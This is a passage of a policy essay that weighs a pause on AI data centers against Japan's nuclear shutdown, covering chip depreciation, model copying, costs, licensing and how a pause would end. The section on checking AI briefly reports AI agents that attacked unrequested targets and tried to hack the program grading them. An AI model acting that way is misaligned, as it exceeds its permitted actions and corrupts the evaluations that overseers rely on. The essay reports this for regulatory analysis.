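**Acceleration factor = exp[(Eₐ ÷ k) × (1/T_low − 1/T_high)]**

Eₐ is the energy needed to set off the damage, usually 0.7 electronvolts for these chips. k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and the temperatures are in kelvins. For a chip that runs at 75°C and sits idle at 25°C, the factor is about 50, so two idle years would cause about as much of this wear as 15 days of use. *Aging-Aware Online Distributed Scheduling for Lifecycle Carbon Reduction in Geo-Distributed Data Centers* (2026) likewise treats heavy use as what shortens a server's life.

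The formula covers only the chips. Pumps, seals and backup batteries age too, and companies have little experience leaving large liquid-cooled halls switched off for years. But a data center can tolerate failures that would stop a reactor. At Onagawa-2, one loose nut kept the whole plant off for nine days. *Story of Two GPUs*, a 2025 analysis of two and a half years of errors on a large US system, found that operators of bigger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cover failures in normal use. If a few percent of the chips didn't start after a pause, their owner could run the rest.

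Obsolescence is the bigger loss. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys in new AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. If that rate held through a two-year pause, a company that paid $30,000 for an accelerator just before the pause could buy the same performance for about $13,500 when it ended. The chip would have lost 55% of its replacement value. Over the range of growth rates that Epoch AI considers plausible, the loss is 46% to 64%.

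The company's books would show a smaller loss. It would write off $6,000 a year over a five-year life, leaving the chip at $18,000. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) explains that this gap arises because accounts spread out what a company paid. When computing gets cheaper quickly, they overstate what the old capacity is worth, even if the chips still work perfectly.

Prices for used AI chips eventually fall steeply. An Nvidia V100 that cost $10,000 in 2018 sold for about $60 in March 2026, according to Cao and colleagues. They also found a 40-gigabyte A100, which cost $12,000 in 2020, selling for $1,900.

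Rents have been much less predictable. By late 2025, the H100's rent had fallen about 70% from its peak of more than $8 an hour, but it then rose again because companies couldn't get enough newer chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the A100's rent rose 20% between March and September 2026, while the share of listed A100s being rented went from 74% to 90%. Ornn sells data on computing prices and also supplied the September figure for the H100, so these findings are not independent. But Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100s under contracts that run into 2029, when the design will be nine years old.

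A pause would itself affect these prices. If one country paused alone, chip companies would keep improving their products for everyone else, and the idle chips would lose value at close to the full rate. In a worldwide pause, chip companies would lose most of their customers and might develop new products more slowly, so the old chips could still be in demand at the restart. The 55% loss is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast for a worldwide pause.

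A pause would still come at a bad time for owners, because most of their equipment is new. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old by December. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that a new data center typically earns back its cost within a few quarters. If so, the older third had probably paid for itself by then, but a pause would have idled many of the newer chips before they had. In 2011, by contrast, most of Japan's reactors were more than 15 years old.

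### Cooling fuel and guarding files

An idle reactor's used fuel needs cooling for years, but an AI chip stops producing heat when its power goes off. A blackout at an idle data center would therefore endanger nobody outside. The owner would mainly have to keep the building dry and guard it against theft. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips costs about $600,000, and a thief could use it elsewhere.

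A trained model presents a different hazard because it is a set of files that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. Switching off the data center that trained it does not delete copies stored elsewhere. Companies such as OpenAI keep the files of their best models secret, but developers of open-weight models publish theirs for anyone to download. Ornn cites counts from September 2026 of 18 to 22 companies offering each of several popular open models. Epoch AI found that in October the best open-weight model was as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. A pause that began then would have left models of that standard publicly available.

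Running a model also doesn't require new chips. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 secondhand V100s and ran it for a year, serving models that included the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. An identical cluster would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026. By Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, 128 V100s are about as powerful as 16 H100s. That is roughly the limit above which the draft by Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare a cluster.

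Old chips use so much electricity that running the 70-billion-parameter model on them would emit more than 40 times as much carbon per word as running it on current chips, assuming an average grid, Cao and colleagues estimate. A cluster of that size also couldn't train a leading model in any reasonable time. But it could keep running a model that a government wanted stopped, and it would fit in a few racks that inspectors might never find.

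An idle reactor becomes less dangerous over time because its decay heat falls on its own. A copied AI model stays as capable as it was, and falling hardware prices let more people run it. Idling data centers therefore deals well with models that haven't been trained yet, since they can't be copied, but does much less about models that are already public.

### Work that can move

Japan's homes, shops and railways couldn't switch to foreign electricity. A manufacturer could build its next factory abroad, but that takes years, and the old factory's customers and workers mostly stay where they are. Nearly all the demand for electricity stayed in Japan, so the government could see what the shutdown cost and ask people to use less.

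Computing customers can switch to another site much more easily than electricity customers can. Anthropic rents accelerators from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and agreed in 2026 to rent a whole data center in Tennessee from its competitor xAI. OpenAI also rents from several clouds. Moving a model between providers takes engineering work, especially if the chips differ, but the model itself can be sent over the internet.

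China's 2021 crackdown on bitcoin mining is the best precedent for one country stopping a kind of computing. Miners earn new coins by using specialized chips to guess the solutions to puzzles. The crackdown cut the network's computing power to 57 exahashes (57 billion billion guesses) a second on June 27, 2021. Miners then moved their machines abroad, and by December 21 computing power had recovered to 194 exahashes a second, close to its level before the ban, according to research at Cambridge Judge Business School. It reached a record 248 in February 2022.

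Many miners stayed in China after the ban. *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) reports that the country still produced 21% of the world's bitcoin in December 2021, more than any country except the United States. Enforcement had failed to stop mining even though it uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat.

AI would be harder to move than bitcoin mining in one respect. Mining machines work almost independently and need little more than power and a basic internet connection. A large training run needs tens of thousands of accelerators with very fast links between them, and few buildings have the power and cooling for that. Foreign data centers also had little spare capacity in 2026, if Ornn's 90% figure for the A100 is typical.

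But the shortage would not last long. Suppose a country with half of the world's AI compute paused alone, and chipmakers sent all their new chips to the rest of the world. Epoch AI expected the world's stock to double or triple again during 2026. Even if it only doubled, the new chips would replace the lost half within about six months, well before Buterin's pause would end, provided companies could find buildings and power for them.

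Under a worldwide pause, operators could not legally move their chips to another country, but some chips would still go missing. US export controls prevent China from buying many advanced chips, and Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024-25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference. At $30,000 per accelerator, that sum would buy at most about 100,000 accelerators, or half a percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. This is too few to undo a 90% cut. A 99% cut, though, would have left only about 160,000 H100 equivalents running legally, so an extra 100,000 running in secret would have mattered a great deal.

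### Fuel bills and investment plans

METI's estimates of the replacement fuel cost for fiscal 2012 to 2014, the three most expensive years, average 3.4 trillion yen, or about 0.65% of Japan's GDP a year. AI investment is several times larger relative to the US economy. Five companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*:

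| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Alphabet | Up to 205 |
| Microsoft | About 170 |
| Meta | Up to 145 |
| SpaceX, which includes xAI | Up to 88 |

That comes to about 2.5% of US GDP, although some of it is not for AI. Epoch AI puts worldwide AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year, equal to 3% of US GDP or almost 1% of world GDP.

The 3% and 0.65% figures measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that pausing AI would cost nearly five times as much as Japan's shutdown did. Japan's utilities burned the fuel they bought and got only that year's electricity from it. The AI companies are buying equipment that will last for several years, and a pause wouldn't destroy it. They would also stop ordering most new equipment during a pause, so part of the trillion dollars would go unspent. The Japanese counterpart to this investment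 is what the utilities spent on building and later upgrading their reactors.

The counterpart to Japan's fuel bill is the value of a year's lost computing. Renting 16 million H100 equivalents for a year at $2.10 to $3.28 an hour would cost between $290 billion and $460 billion, or 0.25% to 0.4% of world GDP. At late 2025 capacity, a full worldwide pause would have cost a smaller share of the economy than Japan's shutdown did. If computing capacity triples in 2026, the cost at the same rents would be roughly 1% of world GDP, somewhat more than Japan paid. METI's method probably overstated Japan's cost, and rents probably understate the value of computing to its users.

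The cost of pausing AI data centers would also rise faster than the cost of Japan's nuclear shutdown did. Japan's lost nuclear output barely changed after the first year, so the cost of the shutdown mostly followed the price of fuel. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If rental prices for computing power hold up, a pause in 2028 would cost several times as much as one in 2026.

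The five AI companies would enter a pause with less certain income than Japan's utilities had. In the third quarter of 2026, all of them except Microsoft spent more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in. The companies could stop the outflow by canceling orders, which a utility with finished reactors couldn't do, but their suppliers would then lose most of their sales. Kyushu Electric's lenders could count on higher regulated prices, but no ministry sets the price of computing, and the AI companies would have almost no computing to sell during a full pause.

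## Rules for an AI pause in light of the Japanese record

Japan found it much easier to stop its reactors than to restart them. A government that wanted a compute pause to be temporary would need to settle four things that Japan mostly improvised: how the pause begins, who pays for idle equipment, what a company must show before it resumes, and how the pause ends.

American politicians have started drafting such rules. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington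 will soon shift. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a milder law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but wants the government to slow it down.

### Earlier comparisons with nuclear power

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this research concerns the atomic bomb, arms races and treaties. Domestic safety regulation is only one of the four areas it covers. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, changes quickly and is hard to detect. A commentary from RSIS (2023), a Singapore research institute, similarly contrasts massive nuclear plants with the ordinary offices from which criminals could misuse AI. Hatz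 replies that the differences can also be instructive, since it is useful to know that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Some writers focus on how accidents affected the nuclear industry. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. It cites an analysis that associates the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) counts Japan's long shutdown among the backlashes that hurt the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese officials before Fukushima followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge."

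None of these writers seems to have examined how Japan paid for its idle reactors or restarted them. The lessons below are therefore inferences from the Japanese record, except where a named writer makes the argument.

### Starting a pause

Japan's reactors all stopped within 14 months because each one needed approval to restart after its periodic inspection. Data centers face no similar requirement today. A government that wants to be able to pause AI should create a permission that companies have to renew, and do so before an emergency.

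Amodei's proposals would come close. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. A federal agency or a licensed auditor would provide outside oversight, and the government would block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). A government could use this system to stop the industry by approving nothing, though Amodei doesn't intend it for that purpose.

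| Permission a government could withhold | When a company needs it | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for a new data center | Once per site | Everything already built |
| Approval to release a new model | Once per model | Training, and all existing models |
| Approval to start a training run | Once per run | Runs already under way, and all existing models |
| Buterin's chip signature | Every week | Chips made without the component |

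A compute pause probably couldn't take 14 months to phase in, as Japan's nuclear shutdown did. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by six weeks, about a tenth of that time, and Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, it would grow 3.6-fold in 14 months unless the government also kept new chips from starting up. Japan's power companies used the advance notice to find other fuel, but an AI company could use it to rush through training runs or send copies of its models abroad.

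Refusing approval for new training runs would work faster, because runs already under way would end within months and no others would begin. Existing models would stay in service, though, so companies could keep using them for research.

Buterin's proposed weekly signatures would take effect fastest, but only on chips that contain the special component. If every new chip had one from now on and the world's stock kept tripling each year, older chips would take about two years to fall to a tenth of the stock and about four to fall to a hundredth. Until then, withholding signatures couldn't achieve the 90% and 99% cuts Buterin has in mind. If the stock only doubled each year, the waits would be more than three and six years.

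In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, proposes that manufacturers stop making chips that can train models and instead build "inference-only" chips that can only run approved models. These would also replace the chips now in use. Krueger says governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. The remaining 0.1% would be about 16,000 H100 equivalents, based on the stock at the end of 2025. The unexplained server shipments from Malaysia to China could contain up to six times as many, so 99.9% looks optimistic.

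The main objection to copying Japan's method is that it let officials make an enormous decision without admitting it. No one had to justify a full shutdown, say how long it would last or compensate anyone. American companies would surely sue over refusals that had no legal basis, and they might win, as RWE did in Germany. The objection is valid for Japan, but a better law could address it. Congress could specify in advance what evidence of danger would let a regulator stop issuing approvals, and require a vote within, say, 60 days to continue the pause. This would still allow a quick stop while making someone take responsibility for it.

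### Paying for idle data centers

Most of Japan's power companies got no payment for idling their reactors and passed much of the cost on to customers, so the companies and the businesses that used their electricity had a strong reason to want restarts. Japan Atomic Power, by contrast, has relied on basic fees and still owns two idle reactors.

If a pause were meant to last a year or two, leaving the companies uncompensated would be the bigger danger, because they would work to end it early. They have the means to do so. According to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Sanders spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars in campaign contributions and lobbying by technology companies.

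Japan's experience suggests that such a lobby doesn't always win, because governors, judges and the Nuclear Regulation Authority could all block restarts. But a pause enacted as an ordinary law would lack those protections, since Congress could repeal it at any time.

A government could pay companies enough to survive a pause without making it profitable. A $30,000 accelerator loses $6,000 of book value each year, so covering that loss for the 16 million H100 equivalents in use at the end of 2025 would cost about $100 billion a year. This estimate leaves out buildings and staff, which would raise it, and the lower price of newer chips for the same performance, which would reduce it. The payment would be between a fifth and a third of what the computing would rent for, so owners would still want to resume work.

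Such payments would reward whoever had built the most, and might encourage others to build more to get paid. Paying only for equipment bought before a set date would limit this. The payments should also shrink over time. Japan Atomic Power's fees have let everyone involved put off a decision about Tsuruga-2, and an AI company with a permanent income from idle chips could likewise put off deciding what to do with them.

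Krueger wants an indefinite moratorium. Standby payments would be hard to justify under one, because there would be no restart to prepare for. Germany's approach of closing plants by law and settling with their owners fits that case better. A government that didn't expect large-scale training to resume could buy the chips or help their owners switch to inference.

Companies could also pay in advance through compulsory insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues from nuclear power's history that clear liability and compulsory insurance would give AI insurers a reason to study the risks and encourage safer designs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes something similar among US nuclear operators, whose mutual insurer has close links to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the body through which they police one another. Both works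 also consider government regulation necessary. But this model suits accidents better than pauses, because an insurer that had to cover the cost of a pause would want governments never to order one.

### Deciding what is safe enough

Japan stopped its reactors first and wrote the standard for restarting them later. The Sanders-Casar bill would follow the same order, pausing advanced AI until a new agency is running and has "clear rules and model review processes," according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Before the bill, the blog Astral Codex Ten had described a pause that lasts only until a regulator exists, in a passage reproduced on the page *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

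The table applies Japan's timetable to a pause that begins in January 2027.

| Step | Months after the Fukushima accident | Same interval from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| New regulator opens | 18 | July 2028 |
| New safety rules take effect | 28 | May 2029 |
| First basic design approval | 42 | July 2030 |
| First reactor back in commercial operation | 54 | July 2031 |

At Japan's pace, the bill's pause would last until about May 2029, longer than Buterin's one or two years, and the first approved model might come a year or more after that. An AI agency could move faster because it wouldn't have to wait for construction work such as seawalls. But it would have much less existing work to draw on than Japan's regulator, which could borrow from international guidelines and decades of reactor engineering.

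AI has useful measures of ability but no agreed measure of safety. Deutscher reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, want developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each new capability threshold. They also recommend monitoring perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It can show that a model has become more capable, but not whether the model will obey its operators. Amodei wants improvements in safety to match improvements in ability, but doesn't define what would count as a match.

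These proposals resemble Japan's 2011 stress tests, which set no standard for passing. Under the 2013 rules, by contrast, reviewers judged plants on questions they could settle, such as whether a fault had moved in the past 120,000 years.

Some parts of AI safety could have a standard like that soon. Amodei suggests that auditors stage simulated cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its models from theft, and a regulator could set a pass mark. It is much harder to determine whether a model will behave well in situations that nobody has tested. If developers had to prove that their models posed no danger, as Japan Atomic Power had to with the fault near Tsuruga-2, perhaps no advanced model could pass.

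Regulators could impose a general duty of care on AI companies. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* points out that nuclear operators have a legal duty to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable." A regulator can apply that duty without knowing exactly how safe a plant is, by asking whether the operator has done everything reasonable. But what counts as reasonable depends on what other companies do. If the whole industry lacks a reliable way to control its models, a company could meet the duty and still be dangerous.

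Having a standard ready before a pause would be better, but Buterin gives a good reason to doubt that an early one would last. California's proposed law SB-1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. *d/acc* recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon afterward trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. Japan's rules also benefited from investigations of the accident. Legislators could reasonably leave the technical thresholds open and settle in advance three things that Japan hadn't settled in 2011: who will decide, what evidence companies must hand over and how long a review may take.

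### Who could check, and how to catch selective evidence

As of December 2026, no US agency can refuse a license to an AI model. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models but doesn't license them. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model under the EU's AI Act. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and a model could do harm before then, while its developer is using it internally.

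The nearest thing to an inspector is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. A White House agreement with AI companies encourages similar steps across the industry. Embedded evaluators might one day supply a regulator with trained staff, but they have no power to stop a company from doing anything.

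They could help with the problem the NRA could not solve at Hamaoka, where Chubu Electric showed reviewers only the earthquake simulations that suited it. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The remedy for selective earthquake simulations would also work for AI, with companies registering each safety test in advance and reporting every result. Evaluators with access to a company's records could look for missing tests.

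One advantage in checking AI is that a regulator with access to a model can repeat a test on the same system as often as it likes, whereas nobody can repeat the geological history of Tsuruga. But the model may interfere with the test. Ball describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the program grading their work. Regulators would therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on a model's cooperation, such as records of what it did in ordinary use.

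Embedded evaluators could also become too friendly with the companies, as Japan's old regulator did. Rotating them between companies and paying them from a public levy would help. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers would also help, since a tip from one exposed the fraud at Hamaoka.

### Ending a pause

In Japan, the NRA, a governor or a judge could each keep a reactor idle, but nobody could promise that it would restart. Buterin's chips would have the same weakness, because they would need signatures from all three international bodies to run, and any one body could keep the world's AI chips off indefinitely. Requiring all three signatures is a sensible protection against recklessness, but it makes a pause much easier to start than to end. After a year, the rule could change so that keeping the chips off required two of the three bodies to agree.

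A fixed end date would let companies plan, which Kyushu Electric struggled to do without restart dates. But if safety research went badly during the pause, the government would face the same danger when it ended. Anthropic's delay combines a date with a condition. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that training will begin in January unless the company is dissatisfied with its progress on security and alignment. The company judges its own progress, though, which wouldn't be acceptable in a law.

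Under automatic expiry, a pause would end on a set date unless legislators voted to renew it. Supporters would have to make their case again with current evidence, which no Japanese government ever had to do for the idle reactors. But legislators might vote for reasons other than safety. Japanese opinion moved toward restarts when energy prices rose, and a vote on AI could similarly depend on a recession or news of a Chinese breakthrough. Krueger would presumably reject any expiry date, and so might Scher and colleagues, who think their agreement might have to last for decades.

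Much of this disagreement is about what comes after the expiry date. If nothing replaces the pause, companies have a strong reason to wait it out. If a licensing system replaces it, a company that made no progress on safety would still be unable to train its next model. The Sanders-Casar bill would require federal approval for advanced systems after the pause, but it sets no deadline for the agency to write its rules. Adding a deadline, with a simple interim standard in case the agency missed it, would remove the bill's closest resemblance to Japan's shutdown.

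A government could also lift a pause in stages. Japan restarted reactors one at a time, which was fairly harmless because Sendai-1 took no customers from the plants still waiting. AI companies compete directly, so the first one allowed to resume training could gain a lasting lead. It would be fairer to allow one kind of work at a time for all companies, starting with existing models, then smaller training runs, then the largest ones under inspection. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would rule out such a cautious restart.

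Local governments could become another obstacle. Giella counts 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers that voters approved in the November 2026 midterms, while Krueger counts 40 of 41 that went against the industry. Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose having an AI data center built in their area. Neighbors have less to fear from a data center than from a reactor, but they may still object when it restarts after two quiet years. Japan never clearly decided who counted as local. A pause law could define this at the start and specify whether existing data centers need anyone's consent to resume.

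### The case that Japan coped

Supporters of a pause can fairly say that Japan got through a shutdown many people would have thought impossible to manage. It lost the source of almost a third of its electricity just after a major disaster and without a plan. Even by METI's high estimate, the extra fuel cost less than 1% of GDP a year. The economy still grew, no regional power company defaulted, and reactors that had stood idle for more than a decade ran again with only minor problems.

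Electricity was also much harder to give up than AI. Japan had depended on it for a century, while hardly anyone used a chatbot before late 2022. If a country could idle a major industry over a danger that had caused roughly 1,360 deaths, it could do the same over a technology whose developers warn of catastrophe. Krueger, who does not cite Japan, similarly argues that AI development is a huge investment in physical devices, which governments can control, and "isn't a force of nature."

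The weak point in this argument is that Japan could burn gas instead, and no other country gained an advantage by keeping its reactors on. A pause on AI data centers would have no such substitute, and rival countries might use the time to catch up. Japan's experience shows that a rich economy can absorb a cost of this size, but not that other countries would stop too.

### The case that the shutdown did more harm than good

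Japan's nuclear shutdown began as a series of short delays, each easy to defend. Nobody chose a shutdown of more than 15 years, yet 18 reactors are still idle. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) attributed more deaths to the shutdown than to the accident itself. Even if that claim is too strong, the shutdown probably caused more deaths than it prevented. Sanders assumed that stopping is the safe choice when he told the Senate that he would "rather be safe than sorry," but it probably wasn't the safe choice in Japan.

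The same argument could be much stronger for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause delayed cures that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, 6 million people would die as a result, and a pause that lasted for years, as Japan's did, would lead to far more deaths.

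These deaths would be just as hard to see as the Japanese ones. People notice an accident, but they don't notice a cure that arrives late. The Astral Codex Ten passage says that regulation usually does prevent bad things but prevents good things too, and cites the US nuclear regulator, founded in 1975, as having avoided any major accident. (This leaves out Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown.)

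However, the result of the Japanese comparison depends on the danger having been limited. Another accident like Fukushima would have killed perhaps 1,400 people. Many supporters of an AI pause fear that AI could kill everyone, about 8 billion people. On that view, a one-year pause that caused 6 million deaths would still be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 1,400.

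Nobody can measure a probability like that, and a pause could raise it, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. People who think the chance of extinction is several percent will find one in 1,400 a low threshold, while those who think it negligible will think a pause repeats Japan's mistake on a larger scale. Japan's record can't settle that disagreement, but it is more useful for deciding how long a pause should last, because the losses grow with every year of delay, while the benefit depends on what researchers achieve in that time.
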